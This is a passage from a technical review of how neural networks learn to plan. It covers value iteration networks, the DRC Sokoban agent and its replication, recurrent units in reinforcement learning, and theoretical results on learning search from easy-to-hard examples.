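*Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results by route length for networks trained by imitation on 25 × 25 mazes in which a turn counts as a move. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Internal steps | Routes of 1–60 moves | 60–130 moves | 130–230 moves |
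|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 60 | 96.5 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| VIN | 300 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPPN | 60 | 99.1 | 28.9 | 1.3 |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9 | 77.0 | 20.7 |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7 | 92.3 | 90.1 |

The 300-step value iteration network (VIN) failed even on short routes. Weights that carry out value iteration would still give the right answer after 300 steps, so this was a failure of training. The gates in the gated path planning network (GPPN) prevented this failure, but the GPPN didn't use the extra steps to plan further. At 60 steps it was better than the VIN on short routes and worse on longer ones, a difference that a single average over all routes would hide. It also needed 103 GB of memory for 300 steps, compared with 3.1 GB for the VIN.

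The *Highway VIN* groups its steps into blocks. With 300 steps, it has 30 blocks of ten updates each. The first update in a block is a normal VIN update, which uses the value of the best action. During training, the other nine use the value of a randomly chosen action, which sends gradients through parts of the network that a strict maximum would ignore. After training, all ten use the best action. At each square, the block compares every later result with the first and keeps the larger, so a bad random choice can't lower the value. It then takes a weighted average of the values it kept, which gives gradients a shortcut around the intermediate steps. A VIN with these shortcuts but without the random updates also collapsed at 300 steps.

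DT-VIN, with its map-dependent kernels, went much further using a simpler method. Its 5,000 "layers" are internal steps, since they all use the kernels computed from the map. For a maze whose shortest route has l moves, training applies a loss to the action at every tenth step from step l onward. Gradients from the earlier losses pass back through fewer steps, and the later losses train the network to keep a correct answer. Applying the loss at every step, including those before l, gave worse results than applying it only at the last, presumably because the early losses penalize wrong answers before information about the goal has arrived.

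On 35 × 35 mazes with routes of 200 to 300 moves, DT-VIN with 600 steps reached the goal in 99.8% of attempts. Highway VIN succeeded in 54.4%, and the VIN and GPPN failed completely. On 100 × 100 mazes with routes of 1,200 to 1,800 moves, DT-VIN with 5,000 steps succeeded in 88.7% of attempts, averaged over three runs. Wang and colleagues trained DT-VIN on correct actions and needed the length of the shortest route for every training example. They suggest that an agent learning from reward could estimate this length, but they didn't test it. The results show that gradient descent can train a long planning computation when it has correct answers at many points along the way, which is far more guidance than reward provides.

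### How much planning to build in

A designer can also build a search tree into the network. The network uses a learned transition function to predict a hidden vector for the state after each action, then repeats this from each new vector down to a fixed depth. It then passes the predicted rewards and values back to the first actions. Every operation has a gradient, so the usual training methods can adjust the whole tree. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017) uses this kind of tree to estimate values in TreeQN and to form a policy in ATreeC. Both did better than similar networks without trees on a box-pushing task and a set of Atari games. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) takes its name from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising branches more often than others.

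A tree doesn't need a grid or a list of states, but like any forward search it grows exponentially with depth, whereas a grid update takes the same amount of computation at every step. *TreeQN and ATreeC* leaves the efficient training of deeper trees to future work, along with transition functions that give interpretable plans. The second matters for deciding whether such a network plans, because if training rewards only good values or actions, the transition function doesn't have to predict real future states, and the tree may just provide useful extra computation.

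Another option is to train the update separately, as Deac, Bacon and Tang did with their message-passing network. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) placed a network of this type, called an *executor*, inside a reinforcement learning agent after training it only on random graphs. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones, helped connect the executor to environments where the states and transitions were unknown. The agents matched or outperformed suitable baselines, often with little data or in conditions unlike those in training, and the same executor worked in different environments.

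A weaker form of this help is to start training from hand-written weights. Tamar and colleagues had only 200 training maps for a task in which a particle had to move among obstacles, so they initialised the VIN's kernels with ordinary grid moves. On new maps, the particle finished at an average distance of 0.35 from the target with the VIN, compared with 0.59 with a convolutional network.

Built-in planning helps only if the task requires planning. Tamar and colleagues also tested a VIN on finding pages in a simplified Wikipedia, where it could plan over a small graph of category pages. Starting from the main page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a reactive network on 1,025. Starting from random pages, where the agent may first have to go back up the category tree, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the reactive network on 304.

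Generic recurrent networks have the least built-in structure. The DRC, like the GPPN, combines convolutions with LSTM gates, and it has no built-in maximum, reward map or tree. It also avoids a VIN's limit of one value per square, which is too little for Sokoban. This freedom is mostly a disadvantage when an engineer knows that the task is a maze, as the results on long routes show. It is more useful for testing whether gradient descent can discover planning, because part of a VIN's ability to plan comes from its designer. Ghugare and colleagues' 2026 comparison of recurrent blocks is therefore relevant evidence, because its agents had no built-in planner.

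## Training from reward alone: what was done and what was found

Guez and colleagues gave the DRC no planner, search procedure or examples of good moves, so any planning the trained agent does must have been learned from reward.

### The parts of the agent

In Sokoban, the agent sees an 80 × 80 pixel image. Two convolutional layers, called the *encoder*, turn the image into 32 numbers for each of 100 squares, which make up the eight-by-eight playing area and the wall around it.

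Each module is a ConvLSTM, which places an LSTM unit at every square and computes its gates with convolutions. It keeps 32 memory values and 32 output values per square. To update them, it reads a 3 × 3 patch of squares from the encoded image, from the module below and from its own previous output. Guez and colleagues most often used DRC(3,3), which has three modules and three internal steps, so it makes nine module updates before each action.

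Two more connections help information travel. A pooled channel takes the largest and the average value of each output over the whole board, passes them through a linear layer and gives the result to every square at the next internal step. The other connection feeds the top module's output from one internal step into the bottom module at the next. An extra input marks the edge of the board. After the last internal step, a layer of 256 units takes the top module's output for all the squares, together with the encoded image, and produces the action probabilities and a value estimate.

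Guez and colleagues tested the agent with some of these parts removed. Without the pooled channel, it learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good, so local messages alone are enough. Without the link from top to bottom, results were slightly worse and varied more between runs. The gates mattered most. A plain convolutional recurrent network without them trained unstably, but a simpler module with one gate, no separate memory and half as many weights performed almost as well as the full ConvLSTM.

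### Levels and training

The *unfiltered* levels come straight from a random generator, and 900,000 of them form the training set. To get *medium* levels, Guez and colleagues kept only those that a trained DRC(1,1), modified to forget its hidden state at every environment step, failed in ten attempts. That network has one internal step and no memory, so extra computation ought to help most on the levels it fails. The 3,332 *hard* levels are those that a DRC(3,3), trained on a mixture of the two easier sets, also failed ten times.

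The training algorithm is an actor-critic method called V-trace. Two hundred copies of the agent play levels with slightly outdated weights while a central learner updates the weights. V-trace corrects for the delay by adjusting each action's influence according to how likely the current policy is to choose it. The return g in the policy gradient uses rewards from only a short stretch of play, plus the agent's own value estimate for everything after it. A small bonus for spreading out the action probabilities keeps the agent trying alternatives.

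Most of the reported results are for the agent after a billion environment steps of training. An episode lasts at most 120 steps, so the agent played more than eight million episodes, or at least nine per training level on average. This is a lot of experience, but the only solved levels in it are those the agent solved itself.

### How well it played

The table shows the percentage of unfiltered test levels that each agent solved. The residual network is a deep feedforward network in which each block adds its output to its input. The imagination-augmented agent learns an explicit model and uses it to simulate 15 moves ahead. ATreeC has a built-in search tree.

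| Agent | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| Residual network | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| Imagination-augmented agent | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM without spatial layout | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | 12 | 56 |

Apart from the LSTM, the agents with the most planning built in did worst. But Guez and colleagues tuned the DRC on Sokoban, and the imagination-augmented agent had scored 90% in its original tests, where its model was trained in advance. A VIN is also poorly suited to Sokoban. On 32 × 32 mazes, where its structure fits the task, it solved 80% after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC. After ten million steps the DRC was slightly ahead, 99% to 97%.

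The final scores on unfiltered levels are weak evidence about planning, because even an ordinary convolutional network with no recurrence solved 92% of them. The DRC's lead is more impressive early in training and on harder levels. When Guez and colleagues trained agents on medium levels, the best agent solved 95% of new medium levels.

### Layers against repeated steps

DRC(1,9), with one module and nine internal steps, learned less well than DRC(3,3), with three modules and three steps. Both make the same number of module updates, but DRC(1,9) has only as many weights as DRC(1,1), so repeated steps alone don't explain how well DRC(3,3) learned. DRC(9,1), with nine modules and a single step, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about equal on unfiltered levels. On medium levels it finished ahead, with 94% against 91.5% after a billion training steps.

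Repeating the stack within an environment step therefore helps the agent learn early, but a deeper stack can replace this repetition. Repetition across steps may still be necessary, because DRC(9,1) carries its hidden state from one environment step to the next and applies the same weights to it at every move. The residual network has depth without this memory, and it did worse than DRC(3,3).

DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard levels, taking under 48 minutes of computation for the whole set. An explicit tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took ten hours.

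### Fewer levels, more boxes, more time

Guez and colleagues next limited the number of different training levels. With 10,000, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1), although one might have expected the larger network to memorise more. The same difference appeared when they trained both networks to imitate an expert, so it doesn't depend on which levels the agents solved during their own exploration.

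With only 1,000 levels, both networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. This differs from supervised learning, where a smaller training set is normally easier to memorise. Guez and colleagues suggest that an agent can't memorise the solution to a level it has never solved, and that a large set contains enough easy levels to lead the agent gradually towards harder ones.

All the training levels had four boxes. On levels with seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and still solved over 90%, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points. The imagination-augmented agent had a reported loss of 34 points in the same test. Adding boxes leaves the board the same size and presumably preserves many of the local patterns the agent has met before, so a large set of learned reactions might also carry over to the new levels. The smaller network's much larger loss is harder to explain this way, though that network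 may simply have learned a poorer set of reactions.

In the last test, Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps. On 5,000 medium levels, success rose by about 5%, averaged over five trained networks. Nothing else had changed, so the improvement came from the extra computation. A simple LSTM without spatial layout did not improve.

### The replication

Other researchers found these results hard to reproduce. In one earlier attempt, the network learned considerably more slowly and its performance peaked lower. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained five runs of each architecture on the unfiltered levels for two billion environment steps. Their learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the residual network matched the original ones, but their DRC(1,1) was less stable and did not match. The latest version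 of the paper, from May 2025, examines two networks in detail.

| Environment steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | Residual, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | Residual, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 93.1% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 95.4% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 97.9% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

By the end of training, the two networks perform almost equally well on unfiltered levels but remain far apart on medium levels. The replication also corrects the reported network sizes. Guez and colleagues had listed about two million weights for DRC(3,3) and 52.6 million for the residual network. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1.29 million and 3.07 million in theirs, and the original team confirmed to them that some of the published numbers were typographical errors. The residual network is therefore about 2.4 times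 the size of the DRC, not 25 times.

Researchers now commonly study the replicated network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses its weights. Bush and colleagues instead trained their own DRC for 250 million transitions and applied probes and interventions to it.

### When the benefit of thinking appears

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking steps throughout training by subtracting the agent's success rate with no thinking steps from its rate with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million environment steps, less than 4% of the run. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then stayed steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, while the agent's success on medium levels without thinking steps was still rising.

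They guess that the agent learns better when to take time on medium levels, and so depends less on the extra time it is given. It may also need less time because it has learned to plan faster or to recognise more situations without planning. They did not test these explanations against each other, so a shrinking benefit from extra time doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is planning less.

At the end of training, six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7%. The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions. Much of the improvement came from avoiding early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had none. On one such level, the agent without thinking steps first moved a box to the side, then pushed a second box towards its target and blocked the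 way for a third. With six thinking steps, it dealt with the second box first and solved the level. Extra thinking steps occasionally made things worse, and on another level the agent took a longer route than it would have without them.

### Moving in circles to gain time

An agent gets no extra thinking steps in ordinary play, but it can gain them by walking in a loop. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes does this without touching a box, which leaves the board unchanged. Each move incurs a penalty of 0.1, ten times the penalty in the original experiments, but gives the agent three more internal steps. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves.

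If the cycles serve to gain computation, an agent that has already had time to compute should need fewer of them. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. Standing still also had much the same effect as walking in a circle on what the agent did next. When the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves, which is as long as a typical solution on the unfiltered training levels.

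Plans that a probe read from the hidden activity fit this account. Their accuracy score was 51% at the start of cycles, compared with 68% at the same times in other episodes, and they improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a worse plan has more room to improve, and the comparison matched the cases by time but not by the quality of the plan.

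To test whether reward encourages walking in circles, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents with an extra action that does nothing. Each move still reduced the reward by 0.1, while each wait reduced it by 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05, depending on the agent. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited instead of walking in circles. The total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same or fell slightly. After 800 million steps of training, the agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

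The agent's delay depends on how much reward it loses by delaying, as one would expect of behaviour that training shapes. This doesn't show that the delay is useful, because an agent that delayed for no good reason would also learn to do so in the way that loses the least reward. The thinking steps are better evidence, since they improve success and make most of the cycles disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of cycles may be accidental.

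The agent shouldn't pause on every level. With γ = 0.97, a delay of six moves reduces the present value of every later reward by about a sixth. To break even on those rewards alone, the agent has to raise its chance of earning them by about a fifth, for example from 75% to 90%. The average benefit of six free thinking steps is much smaller. Pausing increases the agent's return only if it pauses mainly where its first plan is likely to fail, and it has to learn this from reward as well.

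DRC(1,1) also moves in cycles, but thinking steps remove only about 60% of them. Cycling would not help the residual network, because it computes everything afresh from each image and so has the same activity when it returns to the same position.

### An agent that chooses when to imagine

The DRC can get more time to compute only by making moves. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) gave its agent a separate action for thinking. This action triggers a *rollout*, in which the agent imagines following its own policy for up to eight moves and predicts where it would end up. The network then receives the imagined moves, and whether they reached the goal, as additional input. A rollout takes 120 milliseconds of simulated time and a real move takes 400, so a rollout is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves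 on average.

The agent, a recurrent network with 100 units, moves through a four-by-four maze whose opposite edges join up. It has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible from random places. Five trained agents came close to the best possible performance and used rollouts at about 30% of their decisions. They used more rollouts when the goal was far away and before the first move from a new place. The 94 people who played the same game also thought more in these situations.

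The agent learned to control its thinking, but it did not discover planning from reward alone. Jensen and colleagues programmed the rollout procedure, and trained the agent to predict its next position and the goal's location as well as to maximise reward. The agent used reward to learn when to start a rollout and how to change its policy in response. In the DRC, by contrast, the same reward trained both the habit of taking extra time and the process that uses it.

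### A gated block without a grid

The DRC's success might depend on convolutions that match the layout of the board. Ghugare and colleagues, whose theorems concern what a larger computation budget makes possible, also trained agents without them. Their *interpolation recurrent unit* (IRU) has only two linear layers, A and B, and one internal step computes

f = σ(A[x, tanh c])

g = tanh(B[x, tanh c])

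c ← f · c + (1 − f) · g,

where x is the processed observation, c is the hidden state and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The single gate f replaces the LSTM's separate gates for keeping old content and adding new. After each step, a skip connection also adds the previous state to the result. A final layer turns the state after N steps into action values or probabilities.

The IRU's state starts from zero at every decision, so an IRU agent, unlike a DRC agent, can't continue an earlier computation after it moves. N therefore strictly limits how much the agent can compute for each action, which makes the effect of N easier to isolate. But Ghugare and colleagues trained a separate agent for each N, as Ritter and colleagues did with the EPN, so their results don't show how extra steps affect an agent that has already been trained.

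Six of their 31 tasks are *online*: the agent collects its own experience. In four *boxpick* tasks, it walks around a grid, picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. It can lift a box out of a corner, so a misplaced box doesn't make the level unsolvable, as it can in Sokoban. It learns these tasks with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action. In two *lightsout* tasks, the agent has to produce a given pattern on a grid of switches, where pressing one flips its neighbours. It learns these with PPO, a policy-gradient method.

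The table gives the final success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. IRU-(5) is the agent with five internal steps.

| Task | IRU-(5) | Residual network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| boxpick-exact-4 | 97.4 | 58 | 37 |
| boxpick-exact-3 | 95.5 | 93.8 | 67.0 |
| boxpick-gen-4-1 | 93.3 | 57.7 | 73.2 |
| boxpick-gen-4-2 | 87.4 | 32.8 | 64.3 |
| lightsout-4x5 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
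| lightsout-3x3 | 100.0 | 66 | 1.5 |

The boxpick agents trained for 500 million environment steps according to the paper's figures and settings, though its text gives five million. In these tasks, the feedforward network and the IRU agent each have roughly 500,000 weights, and the residual network has three million. On boxpick-exact-3, the residual network's score is within the margin of error of the IRU agent's, and halfway through training it was higher, at 89.1% to 82.6%.

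Ghugare and colleagues suspect that the residual network overfits to the tasks it has seen, citing its larger variation between runs. That variation could just as well come from unstable training. The residual network did worse than the much smaller feedforward one on both "gen" tasks, and the researchers kept the standard training settings for every architecture. Its failures may therefore be better evidence of how hard it is to train than of the value of repeating a step.

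Comparing IRU agents with each other avoids this problem, since they have the same weights to adjust. Success rose with the number of internal steps, in some tasks up to eightfold between one step and ten. But on the boxpick tasks, it often peaked at five steps.

The lightsout results are striking, but they are weak evidence of planning. The order of switch presses doesn't affect the final pattern, and pressing a switch twice cancels out, so linear algebra can solve the puzzle without searching through sequences of moves. A network that needs several computation steps to solve it may be repeating some computation other than planning.

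### Tasks longer than those in training

For each online task, Ghugare and colleagues also prepared test problems that need more moves than any in training. In the "exact" tasks, the agent trains on carrying boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and is tested on carrying them between opposite quarters. In the "gen" tasks, only one or two boxes start away from their targets during training, but all of them do in the test.

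The IRU agents outperformed the feedforward network on all six tests and the residual network on four. Earlier algorithms with standard architectures had never succeeded on the longer version of boxpick-exact-4. The IRU agents still succeeded far less often on these tests than on the training tasks, so they had not learned a rule that works equally well at any distance.

### Learning from another agent's data

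More internal steps could help an agent collect better data, by visiting more useful situations, or make better use of the same data. To separate these two effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a *passive* agent on everything an *active* agent experienced. Both agents used the same learning objective and architecture, but had separate weights and could have different numbers of internal steps. The table shows the passive agent's success rate, averaged over boxpick-exact-4 and boxpick-gen-4-1.

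| Steps of the active agent | Steps of the passive agent | Training tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

When only the learner gets five steps, its success on the training tasks rises from 0.38 to 0.81, even though it learns from the data of an agent that performs poorly. Giving five steps to the active agent, which collected the data, adds another 0.16 on the training tasks and nothing on the longer ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how well the learner can use its experience, and less from better exploration.

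Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of extra internal steps is greater expressivity, meaning that the network can represent better policies. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because five steps could also make the same policy easier for gradient descent to find. A one-step agent might be able to represent that policy but fail to learn it. In the reverse arrangement, with five steps for the active agent and one for the passive agent, the passive agent did worse than a one-step agent that collects its own data. This may be because it can't represent a good policy or, as the researchers acknowledge, because learning from another agent's actions is harder in general.

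They also estimated where in an episode the extra computation is worth most. Let v be the value function of the five-step agent. If the one-step agent takes over in state s(0) for n moves, receives rewards r(1) to r(n) and leaves the five-step agent in state s(n), the *value of compute* is

v(s(0)) − [ r(1) + γ r(2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(n) + γⁿ v(s(n)) ].

On boxpick-exact-4, this loss was larger the longer the one-step agent stayed in control. It peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their targets. The DRC also takes most of its extra time early. But an IRU agent uses five steps for both the difficult moves at the beginning and the easy ones at the end, because N is fixed.

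### Which recurrent blocks benefited

Repeating a block is not enough. Ghugare and colleagues replaced the IRU with three other blocks on boxpick-exact-4 and gave each the same number of internal steps. An LSTM did slightly better than the IRU, but it has twice as many weights and takes twice as long to run. A residual block that reused its weights did not benefit as much from repetition. A scheme from supervised learning, which keeps two hidden states and updates them in nested loops, also did worse than the IRU.

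Both successful blocks have gates, which is consistent with the instability that Guez and colleagues saw when they removed the gates from the DRC. This comparison covers only one task and standard settings. It supports gates as a sensible default for training with reward, but other blocks might work with more tuning.

### Offline tasks

The remaining 25 tasks, in five environments, are *offline*, meaning the agent learns to reach goals only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Ghugare and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, an offline method, and took the feedforward network's scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

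More internal steps again raised success considerably in three environments where a robot arm has to rearrange objects or solve a puzzle over many moves. The improvement was marginal in two navigation environments, where the agent has to join parts of recorded routes into a new one. This is a little surprising, since route-finding is the standard example of a problem suited to repeated updates. The agent receives no map as input, so it has to learn the layout from the data and store it in its weights, which may leave little for the extra steps to compute when it acts.

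## Why reward gradients find or miss the planning solution

The experiments show that gradient descent can train a network to use extra internal steps when reward is the only signal, but not why this works on some tasks and fails on others.

### Two obstacles

A gradient passed back through N updates is multiplied by N matrices. If each update halves the gradient, about 0.002 of it (0.5⁹) remains after the nine internal steps of DRC(1,9). If each update keeps 90% of the gradient, 0.39 of it remains after nine updates, but only 0.002 after the sixty updates in Bush and colleagues' training chain.

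A factor of 0.5 is realistic early in training. An LSTM gate whose total input is zero is half open, so the direct route through the memory passes back half the gradient at each step. The gradient shrinks more slowly once the network has learned to plan. In value iteration, a small change in the value of the best next state changes the current value by γ times as much. At γ = 0.97, about 76% of the gradient remains after nine updates and 16% after sixty. The gradient is therefore weakest when it matters most, before the network has learned to pass values along.

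The other obstacle is that reward can be rare. Suppose an agent has four moves at every step and only one sequence of ten moves reaches the goal. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million tries (4¹⁰). After a failure, the reward is 0 and the value estimate is close to 0, so the factor (g − v) in the policy gradient is also close to 0 and the weights hardly change.

The average gradient is tiny too. If the agent makes the i-th correct move with probability pᵢ, it reaches the goal with probability P = p₁p₂…p₁₀. Raising the network's score for that move (the number a softmax turns into a probability) increases P at the rate P(1 − pᵢ). For the random agent, this rate is about 0.0000007, compared with 0.19 when the goal is one move away. Even if backpropagation through the internal steps didn't shrink the gradient at all, almost none would reach the earlier steps.

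Finding reward is only part of the difficulty. In Ghugare and colleagues' experiments, extra internal steps helped even when agents learned from the same data, so we also need to explain how a network learns to use those steps.

### Earning reward from partial lookahead

Training may get past both obstacles if goals lie at many distances. Suppose a network can carry information about the goal over k links and acts correctly whenever the goal is at most k links away. Otherwise it guesses among four moves, where one is right and the other three end the episode. If the goal is d > k links away, the network must guess correctly d − k times, so it succeeds with probability 1/4^(d−k).

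The table gives success rates for two sets of tasks like this, and for a third in which the agent chooses once among four corridors. Each corridor is ten links long, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

| Links of lookahead | Goals 1 to 10 moves away, equally often | Goal always 10 moves away | Four corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.0001% | 25% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.0004% | 25% |
| 5 | 53% | 0.1% | 25% |
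| 9 | 93% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each additional link of lookahead raises the success rate by roughly the share of tasks that need it. With mixed distances, an agent without lookahead succeeds about once in thirty tries, and each link adds about ten percentage points. With a fixed distance of ten, an agent with five links succeeds only once in a thousand tries. In the corridors, an agent with nine links succeeds no more often than one with none.

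Using the same weights at every internal step makes gradual learning easier. Suppose each step passes on a fraction q of the goal signal, so q⁹ of it arrives after nine links. A larger q earns more reward on nearby goals, so training on them can raise q. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the signal from nine links away rises from 0.002 to 0.39, even if the agent has never reached a goal that far away. In a linear update, the gradient passes back through the same factors, so it grows too.

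This argument is based on how gradients work and is not a proof. It is consistent with how Tamar and colleagues trained a VIN from reward, starting with goals one move away, and with Guez and colleagues' suggestion that easy Sokoban levels lead the agent towards harder ones. Sokoban gives a reward of 1 for each box on a target, so an agent can get reward from planning for one box before it can plan for four.

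But mixed distances also help an agent that doesn't plan. As an actor-critic agent trains, its value estimates become accurate first near rewarded states and then at earlier ones. The agent can store these estimates in its weights and act on them without lookahead. This account therefore explains how planning could start, but not why it would outperform stored responses.

### A search that gives no credit until it is complete

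Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a supervised task much like the four corridors. A *path-star* graph has a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. The network receives the graph's links in random order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the nodes from start to goal. In each experiment, all the graphs have the same shape and differ only in their node labels.

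They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs by *teacher forcing*, in which the network learns to predict each node from the correct nodes before it. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm no more often than chance, or about one time in five with five arms.

The method makes most of the path too easy, because once the network has the first node of the right arm, it can find each later node by looking up a single link, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for this by giving the trained networks the first node of a random arm. The networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Only the first node requires a search, which the network has to carry out in its hidden layers before it writes anything.

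Learning the search from the first node alone is difficult because the network gets no credit for a partly correct search. Suppose the search takes l successive operations, the network must find each one among c candidates, and one wrong operation makes the answer wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under these and some further assumptions, learning takes time at least proportional to cˡ. With ten candidates and five operations, there are 100,000 combinations.

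Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the network had to write the path backward from the goal, each node required only one lookup, and even networks trained from scratch solved the task. The second change made the network predict the whole path without being given any of the correct nodes. The networks usually could not fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and generalised. The nodes nearest the goal became accurate first, as the partial-lookahead account predicts when each extra link is partly rewarded. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the task, also notes that this second method did not work consistently.

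An agent learning from reward would find the goal easily in this task, since a randomly chosen arm is right one time in five, but it would get no credit for partial lookahead. So frequent reward is not enough for the agent to learn to plan if the reward doesn't depend on how far it searches.

### Training on a range of lookaheads

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers to predict only the next node on a path to a goal, which removes the shortcut that teacher forcing creates. The graphs had up to 41 nodes, with one-way links and no loops, and each network trained on 883 million examples. The *lookahead* of an example is the number of links the network must search to tell the right next node from the wrong ones.

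In ordinary random graphs, a lookahead of one or two is usually enough, and examples that need more are exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs had low accuracy on larger lookaheads, including some that were in its training data, such as five. This fits the rule that one more link adds reward only in proportion to the share of tasks that need it. If each extra link is needed half as often as the one before, the tenth is needed in about one example in a thousand.

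Saparov and colleagues then built graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help. A network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on all their tests. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

They also trained a network on stars with varying numbers and lengths of arms, and it did reasonably well even on the constructed graphs. So a network can learn stars when the arm lengths vary. This result isn't directly comparable to the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because this network also had far more examples and did not have to write out the rest of the path.

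Saparov and colleagues examined the trained networks and found that they track which nodes can be reached from each node. Each layer enlarges these sets of reachable nodes by merging sets from the previous layer. These steps are updates to the network's hidden states, with different weights in each layer, and the training signal is the correct next node. Larger graphs remained hard to learn even with more weights, and letting the network write intermediate steps did not solve the problem. A good range of examples therefore helps a great deal but does not guarantee success.

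### A proof for hidden layers

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) proves that easy examples can determine whether learning is feasible. The task starts with one of N items and changes it over k rounds. Each round applies a fixed permutation, which the network has to learn and store in its weights, and then a second permutation given in the input. The network has to name the resulting item. When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this by repeatedly combining rounds in pairs.

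The negative theorem applies to learners that use only approximate averages over the training data, a standard simplified model of gradient descent. If every example has all k rounds, such a learner needs either a number of averages or a precision that grows exponentially with k. Under the usual conversion from precision to data, this means exponential time or exponentially many examples, even though roughly Nk examples contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations. A partly correct solution does not correlate with the right answer, so the averages don't show which parts are correct.

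Training on one round, then two, then four and so on reduces the number of examples needed to a polynomial in N and k. Mixing all these lengths from the start also works, because the layers then learn in order by themselves. An untrained layer attends equally to every position, so its output contains no information about the question and the next layer receives no gradient. Once the first layer can handle one round, the second can learn to join two rounds.

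The proof uses attention-only transformers with one head per layer and a separate readout for each length. Wang and colleagues fix some weights in advance to match the hand-built solution and train the attention in a few very large gradient steps. The steps of the computation are hidden updates, but each layer has its own weights and the network learns from correct answers. In an experiment with an ordinary transformer, training on four rounds alone failed, while training on a mixture of one, two and four rounds succeeded.

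### A proof for reward, with written steps

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for training on reward. The input lists the links of two separate n-node chains, followed by a starting node. The transformer writes one node after another until it writes the last node of either chain. It receives a reward of 1 if it ends on the chain where it started and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the nodes in between.

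Suppose a share c of the training examples start within a fixed number of links of the end. The training time needed to make every step go forward with probability at least 1 − ε then grows no faster than n²/(cε²). The trained transformer can start anywhere on the chain, including at distances absent from its training examples. If instead every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the transformer's behaviour barely changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with n.

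The reason is that an untrained transformer sometimes jumps to a distant node, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the probability of at least one such jump and S is the success rate without jumps, the expected reward is

(1 − h)S + h/2.

If each step has a 10% chance of a jump, a transformer that starts three links from the end and heads straight for it has a 73% chance of getting there without a jump, so its direction affects the expected reward. From a hundred links away, that chance is about 0.003%. The expected reward is then almost exactly one half whichever way the transformer tends to move, which leaves almost no gradient to follow.

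The theorems cover a transformer whose single attention layer has no softmax. Ran-Milo and colleagues train only the matrix that controls attention, with exact average gradients that lack the noise of real policy gradients. At the start of training, the transformer treats all nodes alike but is slightly more likely to step forward than backward. It has some chance of switching chains, and a rule prevents it from writing the same node twice in a row. The positive theorem also requires every training example to be either very close to the end or far from it. In experiments, learning succeeded without several of these restrictions, including the gap between near and far examples.

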